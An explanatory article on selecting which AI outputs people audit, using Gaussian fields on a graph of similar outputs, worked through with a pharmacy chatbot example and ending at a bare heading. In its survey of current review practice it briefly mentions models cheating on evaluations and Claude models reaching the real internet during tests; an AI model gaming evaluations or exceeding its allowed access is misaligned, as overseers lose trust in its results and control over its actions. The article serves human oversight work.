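# Choosing which AI outputs people should audit, using Gaussian fields on a graph of similar outputs

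## What does it mean to choose which outputs people audit?

Auditing an AI system's outputs means having people read some of them and judge whether each is acceptable. An *output* is anything a person could review, such as an answer, a summary, or a record of what was done by an agent, which is an AI system that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser. An *audit* is one person's review of one output, and its result is a *verdict*, here either pass or fail. The *pool* is the fixed set of outputs to choose from. AI systems produce far more than people can read, so any organisation that wants human review has to choose which outputs to audit. One method links similar outputs in a network, so that a verdict on one output also counts as evidence about its neighbours. It then picks the output whose verdict should be most informative about the rest as the next one to audit.

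Suppose a pharmacy chain has stored 10,000 answers from its customer chatbot and can spare 40 hours of staff time to check them. At six minutes an answer, staff can audit 400 of them, or 4% of the pool. Nobody will read the other 9,600, so what the chain learns about them depends on which 400 it picks and what it infers from the auditors' verdicts.

### How much people read at present

A large AI developer would struggle to audit even the pharmacy's 4%. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If 500 contractors each worked a 40-hour week at the pharmacy's pace, they would read 200,000 conversations a week. Even if every user held only one conversation that week, the contractors would read about one in 4,500. Their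 job is to improve the chatbot's replies, which is not quite the same as auditing a pool, but an audit would face the same shortage of readers.

Agents' records are even harder to audit because they are long. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 case study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need at least 40 minutes for each of these, so the pharmacy's 40 hours would allow at most 60 audits instead of 400. The institute's staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the tasks and relied on message counts, keyword searches and a language model for the rest. The language model did not read every transcript either, and using it to run a single check over 90 failed attempts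 cost about £30.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, met the same limit when it searched its own evaluations for cheating by the models. It had too many models and benchmarks to check every transcript by hand, so three AI reviewers scored the transcripts and CAISI combined their scores (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

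The largest figures come from Anthropic, which in 2026 searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where its Claude models had reached the real internet during tests. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed 920,000 hours to read just the flagged transcripts at six minutes each.

People can also review results for groups of outputs instead of reading individual outputs. In a 2026 pilot that gave outside researchers results drawn from Claude conversations, Anthropic processed about 250,000 conversations per run, and its staff manually reviewed the results for every group of conversations. This approach makes it possible for people to review the results for every group, but they rely on the grouping to have put similar conversations together.

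In most of these cases a program already decides, in effect, what a person will see. The open question is how well it decides.

### Random and chosen audits

The simplest method is for the pharmacy to draw its 400 answers at random. Every answer then has the same chance of being audited, so the share of failures among the 400 is an unbiased estimate of the share in the pool, however the chatbot behaves. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 answers, or 3%, are failures. A random draw will contain about 12 of them on average, and 95% of the time the estimate will be within about 1.6 percentage points of the true share.

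Random audits often miss rare problems. If 20 of the answers recommend a dangerous combination of medicines, there is a 44% chance that 400 random audits will include none of them.

Practitioners therefore mix random audits with chosen ones. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by researchers at the UK institute, CAISI and several other organisations. They consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset, and suggest sampling across different lengths, looking at cases that barely passed or failed, or picking out runs that succeeded suspiciously fast. They also advise reading a larger share of transcripts that are rare but critical. For example, if conversations about mental health crises make up 5% of the total, they should make up more than 5% of the sample.

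These strategies sort transcripts by their own properties, such as length or score. They don't account for how the transcripts relate to one another, which can be very useful to know. Suppose 60 of the pharmacy's answers concern refunds, and the chatbot gave the same wrong deadline in all of them. A reviewer who marks one of them wrong learns something about the other 59, as long as those 59 can be identified.

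Real models sometimes repeat nearly the same failure across many outputs. In the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts, about 30% of one model's 710 attempts were roughly 800 messages long, an unusually large group. In those records, 95% of the model's messages were variants of one apology for not complying. A person who had read three or four of the records would have known what was in the remaining 200. The institute found the group by counting messages and used no graph, so the case supports the premise of the graph method but doesn't test the method itself.

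It is also an easy case. Dubois and colleagues searched another set of cybersecurity transcripts for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed clear refusals because different models worded them differently. Outputs can share a failure without sharing much wording, so whether a program rates them as similar depends on what it compares.

### Three aims that pull the audits apart

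A *selection rule* is a formula that scores each unaudited output to pick the next one to audit. No rule is best in general, because people audit for different reasons. If reviewers have audited two of the 60 refund answers and failed both, which answer should they audit next?

If the pharmacy wants **a prediction for every output**, so that it can decide which of the 9,600 unread answers to withdraw, it should next audit an answer from a large group with no verdicts, or one that lies between a group of passes and a group of failures. Another refund answer would be a worse use of six minutes, because two failures already make the other 58 look bad and a third would change little. Most of the work on Gaussian fields aims to predict every output in this way.

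If it wants **the overall failure rate**, random audits are enough, and the refund answers need no special treatment. Auditing only suspicious answers can mislead, since it might turn up 100 failures in 400 audits, or 25%, from a pool in which 3% fail. The analyst can correct this bias by weighting the verdicts, provided every output had a known, nonzero chance of being audited. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set those chances when a cheap automatic rater scores every item and a more expensive one, such as a person, scores only some. Its best policy uses the expensive rater more often where the cheap one is more likely to be wrong. If the cheap rater is about equally unreliable everywhere, every item gets about the same chance. Weighting can't correct a rule that always audits the top-scoring output, because most of the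 pool has no chance of being audited.

If the company wants **a list of failures**, perhaps because it must contact every customer who received a wrong deadline, its next 58 audits should all go to the refund answers, which are the most likely failures in the pool. But each verdict will be nearly certain in advance, so it will barely help predict anything else.

CAISI's search for cheating is closest to this last aim. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour, and describes starting with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers whose false alarms people could then discard. This procedure finds more failures of the kinds the AI reviewers can recognise, so reviewers should also sample what the automatic tool did not flag, as Dubois and colleagues recommend.

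An organisation can divide its audits between aims. The pharmacy could use 100 audits on a random draw and 300 on a selection rule, but its estimate of the failure rate would be about half as precise as one from 400 random audits. It cannot use a rule built for one aim and report the result as if it served another.

### The audit loop

With a graph, the choice of audits becomes a cycle in which each verdict influences where the next reviewer looks.

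1. **Build the graph.** A model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its *features*, so that answers with similar content tend to get similar numbers. A program then creates one node per answer and links those whose features are close, with heavier links for closer pairs. The result is the *similarity graph*.
2. **Predict.** A *Gaussian field*, which is a joint normal distribution over all the verdicts in the pool, spreads the verdicts given so far along the links. Every unaudited answer receives a value between 0 (pass) and 1 (fail), together with a measure of how uncertain that value is.
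3. **Choose.** The selection rule scores the unaudited answers and picks one.
4. **Audit.** A reviewer reads that answer and records a verdict.
5. **Update.** The program attaches the verdict to its node and recalculates the predictions. The cycle then returns to the choice, until the hours run out.

In the pharmacy's case, the first failed refund answer raises the predicted value of the answers linked to it and lowers their uncertainty. A rule designed to improve predictions across the whole graph will then tend to choose the next answer from another part of it. If the second refund answer had passed, the graph would have had a 1 and a 0 close together, and the predicted values around them would have been in between.

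Only the audit takes reviewers' time. If ten reviewers work at once, the program has to hand out ten answers before any verdicts come in, so it must avoid picking ten that are nearly the same. No verdicts exist at the start, so selection rules that depend on them need a few initial audits, while rules that use only the graph can begin at once.

The loop can only select outputs that are already in the pool. Anthropic's first search for internet incidents, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed that Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident that better selection among the 141,000 would not have found.

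### Where the method comes from, and two doubts about it

The loop joins two lines of work in machine learning. In active learning, a program chooses which items a person should label. In graph-based learning, a program links labelled and unlabelled items by similarity and uses the few labels to predict the rest. Xiaojin Zhu, John Lafferty and Zoubin Ghahramani combined the two in 2003 in *Combining Active Learning and Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. Their program picked the item whose label was expected to reduce the number of wrong predictions most. On artificial data, handwritten digits and text documents, it reached high accuracy with far fewer labels than random selection needed.

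That evidence comes from other tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Hardly anyone would dispute the correct label for a handwritten 7, and pictures of 7s look more like one another than like pictures of 2s. In an audit of chatbot answers, people may disagree about the correct label, and answers with the same label may be no more alike than answers with different labels.

**Verdicts are noisy.** Dubois and colleagues write that human raters "will often disagree and have biases" on subjective qualities such as harmfulness or tone, and they recommend several raters for each item. A second rater for every output would cut the pharmacy's 400 audited answers to 200. Mistakes also do more damage on a graph than in a random sample. If a hurried reviewer passes a refund answer with the wrong deadline, a random sample contains one wrong verdict. In a basic Gaussian field, however, the verdict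 is taken as certain, which pulls the predictions for neighbouring answers towards a pass and lowers their estimated uncertainty. A rule that selects uncertain answers for audit is then less likely to select those neighbours, so reviewers are less likely to find the mistake.

The graph is built from a model's features, which may reflect an answer's subject and wording much better than its correctness. Two of the pharmacy's answers could recommend the same medicine in the same words, one at a safe dose of 5 milligrams and the other at a dangerous dose of 50. A model may well place them side by side, and passing the safe answer would then count as evidence that the dangerous one is also right.

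## How do a few verdicts spread across a similarity graph?

The audit loop makes its predictions with a Gaussian field, a method from Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty's *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003). The three researchers published their work on choosing labels the same year. Newer methods still build on the Gaussian field method, including *DynLP* (2026), which updates predictions as a graph changes.

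Suppose five of the pharmacy's answers, A, B, C, D and E, form a chain in which each is similar only to its neighbors. A reviewer has passed A and failed E, and nobody has read B, C or D.

### Link weights and energy

A common formula for a link's weight is

w_ij = exp(−d_ij² / σ²),

where d_ij is the distance between the features of outputs i and j, and σ is a length that the analyst chooses. Two outputs at distance σ get a weight of 0.37, and two outputs at twice that distance get 0.02. In the chain, every link has weight 1.

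The field gives each output i a value f_i. For an audited output this is the verdict, 0 or 1, and for the others it can be any real number. The *energy* of a set of values is the sum of the squared differences across links, each multiplied by the link's weight:

E(f) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij (f_i − f_j)².

The ½ is there because the double sum counts every link twice. If B and C have the value 0 and D has the value 1, only the link from C to D joins different values, and the energy is 1. If the values instead rise from A to E in even steps of 0.25, each of the four links contributes 0.0625, and the energy is 0.25.

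If B, C and D could only be 0 or 1, the chain would have to switch from pass to fail at one of its four links. The penalty is 1 whichever link is chosen, so four solutions tie, as Zhu (2005) observed in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*. On a large graph, computation is also a problem. The pharmacy's 9,600 unread answers have 2^9,600 possible combinations of passes and fails, and Berberidis and Giannakis (2017) note in *Data-adaptive Active Sampling for Efficient Graph-Cognizant Classification* that the computation needed to find exact probabilities grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Allowing values between 0 and 1 gives a single best solution, which a program can find by solving linear equations. However, the field then no longer describes pass/fail verdicts exactly, which affects how to read its variances.

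### The Laplacian and the field

The graph Laplacian, L = D − W, puts all the links into one matrix. W holds the link weights, and D has each output's total link weight on its diagonal. For the chain, L is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

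Multiplying L on both sides by the list of values gives the energy: E(f) = fᵀLf. The Gaussian field makes low-energy values more probable:

p(f) ∝ exp(−½ fᵀLf).

This has the form of a joint normal distribution with mean zero, with L in place of the inverse covariance matrix. A zero in L, such as the one for A and C, means the two outputs have no direct link, so someone who already knew the value at B would learn nothing more about C from A.

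### Predictions for the unread outputs

Let u stand for the unaudited outputs, l for the audited ones (the technical papers call them labelled), and y_l for the verdicts. The block L_uu contains the rows and columns of L for unaudited outputs, and L_ul contains the entries that connect unaudited outputs to audited ones. The energy is lowest where its derivative is zero, which requires L_uu f_u + L_ul y_l = 0. The solution is the harmonic prediction:

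h_u = −L_uu⁻¹ L_ul y_l.

A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so h_u is also the mean of the field given the verdicts. The covariance of the unaudited values is L_uu⁻¹.

In the chain, the equations are 2B = C, 2C = B + D and 2D = C + 1, with each letter standing for that output's value. They give B = 0.25, C = 0.5 and D = 0.75. The covariance matrix, with rows and columns in the order B, C, D, is

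L_uu⁻¹ = ¼ [[3, 2, 1], [2, 4, 2], [1, 2, 3]].

The diagonal entries are the predicted variances: 0.75 for B and D, and 1 for C. C has the largest variance because it is farthest from any output with a verdict.

Each equation sets an output's value to the average of its neighbours' values. When the links have unequal weights, the average is weighted, so h_i = Σ_j w_ij h_j / D_ii. Mathematicians call functions with this property harmonic.

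A program can also compute the predictions by averaging repeatedly while holding the verdicts fixed. If B, C and D start at 0, the first round raises D to 0.5, the second raises C to 0.25, and later rounds approach 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Zhu proved that the starting values don't affect the result. Averaging uses only the links, so it is practical for large pools. The covariance matrix takes much more computing, since it has 92 million entries for the pharmacy's 9,600 unread answers.

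### The random walk

The harmonic prediction for an unaudited output is also the probability that a random walk starting there ends at a fail. At each step, the walk moves to a neighbour chosen at random, with heavier links more likely. It ends at the first audited output it reaches.

*Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) explains the idea with a man who walks along five blocks of Madison Avenue, turning left or right at random at each corner. He stops when he reaches a bar at corner 0 or his home at corner 5. From corner x, he gets home first with probability x/5. The chain from A to E has four links instead of five blocks, so walks from B, C and D reach E before A with probabilities 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, respectively.

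Link weights change the predictions. If the link between C and D had weight 3, the predictions for B, C and D would be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The heavier link brings the predictions for C and D closer together, and B's prediction rises slightly because C's has risen.

With many verdicts, the prediction is an average of all of them, each weighted by the chance that the walk reaches it first (*Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian*, 2024). One verdict can therefore block the effect of another. Once a reviewer audits C, the pass at A no longer affects D, because every walk from D to A goes through C.

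A prediction of 0.5 can mean that an output sits right between a pass and a fail, or that it is far from any verdict and about equally likely to lead to either. The predicted variance distinguishes these cases, and an electrical analogy shows how. Zhu and colleagues point out that the harmonic predictions are the voltages in a circuit where each link is a resistor with resistance 1/w_ij, the failed outputs are connected to a one-volt source, and the passed outputs are connected to ground.

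The variance at an output is the resistance between it and all the audited outputs joined together. C has two routes to a verdict, each with resistance 2, which combine in parallel to give 1. B has routes with resistances 1 and 3, which give 0.75. An output has low variance if it has many short, heavily weighted routes to audited outputs.

The variances don't depend on the verdicts, so they are the same whether the audits agree or conflict. If A and E had both passed, the predictions for B, C and D would all be 0, but their variances would still be 0.75, 1 and 0.75.

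### What one more verdict changes

The covariances determine how far a new verdict moves the other predictions. If a reviewer gives output k the verdict y_k, the prediction for output i changes to

h_i + (y_k − h_k) × c_ik / c_kk,

where c_ik is the covariance of i and k, and c_kk is the variance of k. The term y_k − h_k measures how surprising the verdict is.

Suppose the reviewer fails C. The surprise is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the covariance of C with each neighbour is half of C's variance, so B rises by 0.25 to 0.5, and D rises by 0.25 to 1. If C had passed, they would have fallen by the same amount, to 0 and 0.5.

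D now has a prediction of exactly 1, although nobody has read it. Both of its neighbours have failed, so every walk from D ends at a fail. A harmonic prediction of 1 means only that every verdict a walk can reach is a fail, and there may be only two such verdicts. The pharmacy shouldn't treat it as a 100% chance that the answer is wrong. The field's variance for D is still 0.5.

### Why the variances are only relative

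C has a variance of 1, which is impossible for a pass/fail verdict. If an output fails with probability p, the variance of its verdict is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1 also puts 62% of its probability below 0 or above 1, outside the range of possible verdicts.

The size of the variances depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying every link weight by the same number β divides every variance by β but leaves the harmonic predictions unchanged, since each is still the same weighted average. Zhu includes such a parameter to control how sharply the field peaks around its mean. With β = 4, the variances of B, C and D become 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875, which equal p(1 − p) for probabilities p of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

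That match depends on the verdicts. If A and E had both passed, every prediction p would be 0, and so would every p(1 − p), but the field's variances would still be 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875. So no single scale can make the field's variances equal those of pass/fail verdicts in both cases.

C's variance is a third larger than B's at any scale, so a selection rule that only ranks outputs can use the field's variances. A pharmacy manager could not use them to state how likely an answer is to be wrong. The scale also starts to affect the predictions once the model includes verdict noise, because they then depend on how large the field's variance is relative to the variance of the reviewer's noise.

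### Groups with no verdict

Zhu notes that the harmonic solution exists only if every connected part of the graph contains at least one labelled item. Suppose the 60 refund answers link only to one another, and nobody has audited any of them. A random walk that starts there never reaches a verdict. Adding the same constant to all 60 values leaves the energy unchanged, so minimizing the energy doesn't favour passes over fails. In matrix terms, L_uu has no inverse.

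The usual remedy is to replace L with L + δI, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a small positive number. This adds δf_i² to the energy for each output, which pulls every value slightly towards 0. Berberidis and Giannakis describe δ as the weight of a "self-loop" on each node. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Max-Margin Graph Cuts*, Kveton, Valko and colleagues (2010) explain the same change as adding a sink to a random walk. At each step from output i, the walk ends at the sink with probability δ / (D_ii + δ). The longer a walk takes to reach a verdict, the more likely it is to end at the sink first, so verdicts have less influence on distant outputs.

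A walk that ends in the sink contributes a value of 0. If 0 also stands for a pass, the sink counts as a pass and biases the predictions toward passing. Berberidis and Giannakis criticize methods for this when they code the two classes as 0 and 1 but use a field with mean zero. They use −1 and 1 instead, so that 0 lies halfway between the classes.

In the chain, with δ = 0.1, passes coded as 0 and fails as 1, C's predicted chance of failing drops from 0.5 to 0.41, although C is exactly halfway between a pass and a fail. Reversing the codes changes the prediction to 0.59. With codes of −1 and 1, converted back to a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction is 0.5 either way.

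The bias comes entirely from δ. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006) show in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* that the two codings give equivalent solutions without such a term. A small δ has little effect near an audited output, but the effect grows with distance. On a very long chain with one failed output at the end and δ = 0.01, the output ten links away has a prediction of 0.37 under 0/1 coding. A cutoff of 0.5 would class it as a pass, even though the only verdict on the chain is a fail.

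Treating the two classes equally may not be right for an audit either. If about 3% of the pharmacy's answers are failures, a group with no verdicts should start near 0.03 rather than at 0 or 0.5. The analyst can do this by subtracting 0.03 from every verdict, spreading the results, and adding 0.03 back to the predictions.

The choice of δ has a stronger effect on the variances. In an isolated group of n unaudited outputs, each output's variance includes the term 1/(nδ). For the 60 refund answers, this term is about 17 if δ = 0.001 and about 170 if δ = 0.0001. Berberidis and Giannakis choose δ mainly for numerical stability, so a value unrelated to the audit could determine how strongly a variance-based rule prioritizes such a group. Numerical problems can also remain. *Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* (2022), a study of radar images, keeps the harmonic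 prediction but takes its variances from a related model, because the field's covariance matrix was too unstable to update after each label.

### From predictions to decisions

Classing every output with a prediction above 0.5 as a fail can be a poor way to turn predictions into decisions. The 0.5 cutoff worked badly when Zhu and colleagues tried it on 2,200 images of handwritten 1s and 2s. Most of the predictions came out near 1, the code for the digit 1, so the program classed most images as 1s. Images of 1s still tended to score higher than images of 2s, so the order of the predictions was useful. The researchers concluded that one should not "fully trust" the graph.

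Their correction, *class mass normalization*, uses an estimate q of the share of items in class 1. In an audit, q would be the failure rate. The rule classes output i as a fail if

q h_i / Σ_j h_j > (1 − q)(1 − h_i) / Σ_j (1 − h_j),

where the sums run over all unaudited outputs. Suppose the pharmacy estimates q at 3%, but its harmonic predictions average 10%. The rule then raises the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.78. It improved accuracy a great deal on the digits and less on newsgroup posts. Zhu and colleagues estimated q from labels they had drawn at random, however. A pharmacy that let a selection rule choose its audits would need a separate random sample for this.

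Zhu and colleagues also show how to include another classifier's predictions. They attach an extra node, a "dongle", to each unlabelled item and give it the label that the other classifier predicts. From each item, the random walk moves to the dongle with a small probability η. In an audit, the other classifier could be a judge model, an AI model that grades outputs cheaply but imperfectly. If a judge model fails C in the chain and η is 0.1, C's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.59, and its neighbours' predictions rise by about 0.045 each. When separating odd from even digits, the combination was more accurate than either the field or the other classifier alone.

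The field did especially well on newsgroup posts, where it beat standard classifiers at tasks such as separating posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because people in a discussion quote each other. Two posts in a thread may share few words, but a series of quotations connects them, and nearly all the posts along it belong to the same newsgroup. Chatbot answers also repeat one another's wording, but none of these experiments used AI outputs, so the newsgroup results cannot show whether answers with similar wording deserve the same verdict.

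### Letting verdicts move

The basic field holds each verdict at exactly 0 or 1, however strongly the neighbours disagree. *Label spreading*, from Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, lets the verdicts change. Each output has two scores, one for pass and one for fail, and the program repeats the update

F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y.

F holds the current scores. Y holds the original verdicts, with a 1 for the verdict an output received and 0 everywhere else. S contains the link weights, each divided by the square root of the product of its two outputs' total weights. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much an output's score depends on its neighbours versus its own verdict. When the scores settle, each output takes the class with the higher score.

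Suppose a reviewer has passed one refund answer and failed four others, and the only links run from the passed answer to each of the four, all with weight 1. The Gaussian field leaves the pass unchanged. Label spreading gives the passed answer a final fail score 2α times its pass score, so the pass becomes a fail whenever α is greater than 0.5. Zhou and colleagues used α = 0.99 in their experiments, which would turn this pass into a fail. *Semi-supervised learning*, a guide to the popular Python library scikit-learn, uses 0.2 in its example, which would leave it a pass.

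Zhou and colleagues compared their method, label spreading, with the harmonic method on 3,874 images of digits and 3,970 newsgroup posts. Label spreading made fewer errors on the digits. On the posts, the harmonic method did very well with four labels and worse with about ten. With more labels, it did somewhat better than label spreading. These comparisons started from correct labels, so they don't show which method works better when reviewers make mistakes.

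Overturning a verdict helps if a hurried reviewer has passed a refund answer that gives the wrong deadline. But with α = 0.99, the same calculation would also overturn a correct fail for the answer recommending 50 milligrams if its only neighbours were four approved answers recommending 5 milligrams.

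## Which audits reduce the predicted variance most?

Every audit lowers the predicted variance of some unread outputs, and the size of the reduction can be calculated from the Gaussian field before the audit is done. A selection rule can therefore pick the audit that would leave the least uncertainty in the pool. *A Variance Minimization Criterion to Active Learning on Graphs* (Ji and Han, 2012) proposed this approach. It requires a single number for the uncertainty of the whole pool, and researchers have used two ways to calculate that number.

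### Two ways to add up the uncertainty

If output i has the prediction h_i and would receive the verdict y_i, the squared error is (y_i − h_i)². According to the field, the expected squared error is the variance c_ii. Adding these up over the unaudited outputs gives

R_V = E Σ_i (y_i − h_i)² = Σ_i c_ii = tr(L_uu⁻¹),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *V-optimality* is the rule that minimizes this total.

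The second number applies to a survey. Suppose the pharmacy only wants to know how many of its unread answers would fail. It can add up the predictions, and the error in that count is the sum of the individual errors. The expected square of that sum is

R_Σ = E (Σ_i (y_i − h_i))² = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij = 1ᵀL_uu⁻¹1,

where 1 is a column of ones. This is the *survey risk*, and it includes every entry of the covariance matrix. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) introduced the survey problem in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. A year later, Ma, Garnett and Schneider, in *Σ-Optimality for Active Learning on Gaussian Random Fields*, gave the name *Σ-optimality* to the rule that minimizes the survey risk, and used it to predict the class of each item as well.

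In the chain from A to E, where A has passed and E has failed, the variances of B, C and D add up to 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.5. The survey risk is 5, and the extra 2.5 comes from the covariances, which are never negative in a Gaussian field on a graph. If the prediction for B is too low, the one for C probably is too, so their errors add up in the count instead of cancelling.

### Scoring a single audit

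Once a reviewer has audited output v, its variance is zero. The covariance of every other pair i and j changes from c_ij to

c_ij − c_iv c_vj / c_vv.

Adding up the reductions along the diagonal gives the amount by which the audit lowers the total variance. Adding them up over the whole matrix gives the drop in survey risk. The two scores are

- V-optimality: Σ_t c_vt² / c_vv
- Σ-optimality: (Σ_t c_vt)² / c_vv

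where t runs over all unaudited outputs, including v. Each rule picks the output with the highest score.

In the chain, C's covariances with B, C and D are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so its V-optimality score is (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) / 1 = 1.5 and its Σ-optimality score is 2² / 1 = 4. B's covariances with the same three outputs are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so its scores are 1.17 and 3.

| Next audit | Total variance left | Survey risk left |
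|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| B or D | 1.33 | 2 |

Both rules pick C. After that audit, every path between B and D passes through an output with a verdict, so their covariance is zero and the two totals are equal.

The scores also measure how much we expect a verdict to change the predictions. A verdict on v changes the prediction for t by c_vt / c_vv times the difference between the verdict and its predicted value. The expected square of that difference is c_vv, so the expected squared change in the prediction for t is c_vt² / c_vv. The V-optimality score sums these expected squared changes over the pool. The Σ-optimality score is the expected squared change in the predicted number of fails. To score well, an output must be uncertain and closely connected to other uncertain outputs.

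If nobody has audited anything and the field has no δ term, every variance is infinite and no reduction can be calculated. We can still apply the rules by comparing the variance that would remain after each possible first audit. Auditing C, in the middle of the chain, would leave a total variance of 6, compared with 7 for B and 10 for A, so V-optimality selects C first. *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields* (Ma, Garnett and Schneider, 2012) shows how to find the best first audit for the survey risk from a single eigendecomposition of L.

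### Outliers and cluster centres

The two rules can lead to very different choices on less regular graphs. Suppose a reviewer has passed one answer. A central refund answer is linked to it, and five more refund answers are linked only to the central one, all with weight 1. An answer about parking is linked only to the passed answer, with weight 0.1 (a distance of about 1.5σ).

The parking answer has a variance of 10 and no covariance with the others, so both of its scores are 10. The central refund answer has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with each of the five other refund answers, so its V-optimality score is 6 and its Σ-optimality score is 6² = 36. V-optimality therefore picks the parking answer, while Σ-optimality picks the central refund answer.

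V-optimality squares each effect and then adds the squares, while Σ-optimality adds the effects and then squares the total. Squaring first means that one large effect can outweigh six small ones. Ma and colleagues show algebraically in their 2013 paper that the Σ-optimality score equals the V-optimality score plus the products of the effects on every pair of different outputs. For a given V-optimality score, those products are largest when the effects are equal, so Σ-optimality favours outputs near the centre of a cluster.

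This pattern appeared in a small part of a network of scholars. Both rules picked the same central scholar first. V-optimality then picked outliers at the edge of the graph, while Σ-optimality picked the centres of other clusters.

Squared error under the field is a poor measure of how many predictions are wrong here. The parking answer's predicted variance keeps growing as its link gets weaker, but a pass/fail prediction can only be right or wrong. Auditing the parking answer can correct at most one prediction, while auditing the central refund answer could correct six. This may partly explain why Σ-optimality classifies better in experiments, although Ma and colleagues describe the exact reason as an open question.

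The contrast is even stronger for groups that have no verdicts and no links to the rest of the pool. With the δ term, each output in a tightly linked group of n has a variance of about 1/(nδ). One audit removes nearly all of this variance across the group, so its V-optimality score is about 1/δ regardless of n. Its Σ-optimality score is about n/δ. Auditing one of the 60 refund answers would therefore score about the same as auditing a single stray answer under V-optimality, but 60 times as high under Σ-optimality.

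In some audits, outliers may be worth the time. A chatbot might be most likely to give dangerous advice when asked an unusual question, and finding that advice would barely change a measure of accuracy that counts all outputs equally. Neither rule accounts for how harmful a failure would be.

### Choosing one audit at a time

The pharmacy wants the best set of 400 audits, but there are more than 10^700 ways to choose 400 answers from 10,000. *Current Flow Group Closeness Centrality for Complex Networks* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding the set with the lowest total variance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

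The practical alternative is a *greedy* procedure. The program picks the output with the highest score, updates the covariances as if the reviewer had already audited it, and repeats this until the budget runs out.

Greedy selection can choose a worse set than the best one because it never reverses an earlier pick. Suppose a chain has five unread outputs between a pass and a fail, and the budget allows two audits. The total variance is 5.83. Greedy selection picks the middle output first because it is the best single audit, and the second audit brings the total down to 1.83. Auditing the best pair, the second and fourth unread outputs, brings it down to 1.5. The greedy pair therefore achieves 92% of the best possible reduction.

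Greedy choice works well when audits have diminishing returns, a property called *submodularity*. This means that an audit reduces the risk at least as much when it comes before other audits as when it comes after them. In the chain from A to E, auditing B first lowers the total variance by 1.17, but auditing B after C lowers it by only 0.5.

If extra audits never increase the risk and have diminishing returns, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) proves this guarantee.

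Suppose the best 400 audits would lower the risk by R. At any stage, adding all 400 to the audits already chosen would lower the risk by at least R in total. With diminishing returns, the reductions from adding each of them alone must sum to at least the gap between the current reduction and R. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/400 of the gap, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After 400 picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/400)^400, or about 37%, of R.

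Ma and colleagues proved in a 2012 paper that both totals satisfy these conditions on a graph. They also extended the guarantee to outputs that take different amounts of time to audit.

### Why audits on a graph have diminishing returns

The covariance matrix can be written as a series of random walks:

L_uu⁻¹ = (I + P + P² + …) D_uu⁻¹,

where P contains the probabilities of stepping from one unaudited output to another. The covariance of i and j is the expected number of visits to j by a walk that starts at i and ends at the first audited output, divided by j's total link weight.

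Auditing v turns it into a stopping point, so walks that used to continue through v no longer count toward the covariances, which can fall but never rise. If reviewers have already audited other outputs, some of those walks end before they reach v, so auditing v removes fewer of them. In the chain, auditing B lowers C's variance by 1/3, but only by 1/6 if reviewers have already audited D.

This holds for every entry of the matrix, as Li and colleagues also proved in a different way. It therefore holds for the sum of the diagonal and the sum of all entries. Chen and Wei proved in *On the Supermodularity of Active Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning with Stieltjes Matrix Regularization* (2018) that the total variance also has diminishing returns when the labels contain random noise with a known, constant variance.

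A *Gaussian process*, the general model that allows any valid covariance matrix, may lack this property. Suppose a thermometer's reading is the room's temperature plus an independent error. Measuring the error first gives no information about the temperature, but measuring it after reading the thermometer determines the temperature exactly, so the measurement is more useful when it comes second.

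This happens because the reading creates a negative correlation between the temperature and the error, which were previously uncorrelated. For a given reading, a higher temperature means a lower error. Statisticians call a variable with this effect a *suppressor*. Ma and colleagues proved that a Gaussian field on a graph has no suppressors, so the correlation between two unaudited outputs never grows as reviewers audit others.

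### What the guarantee covers

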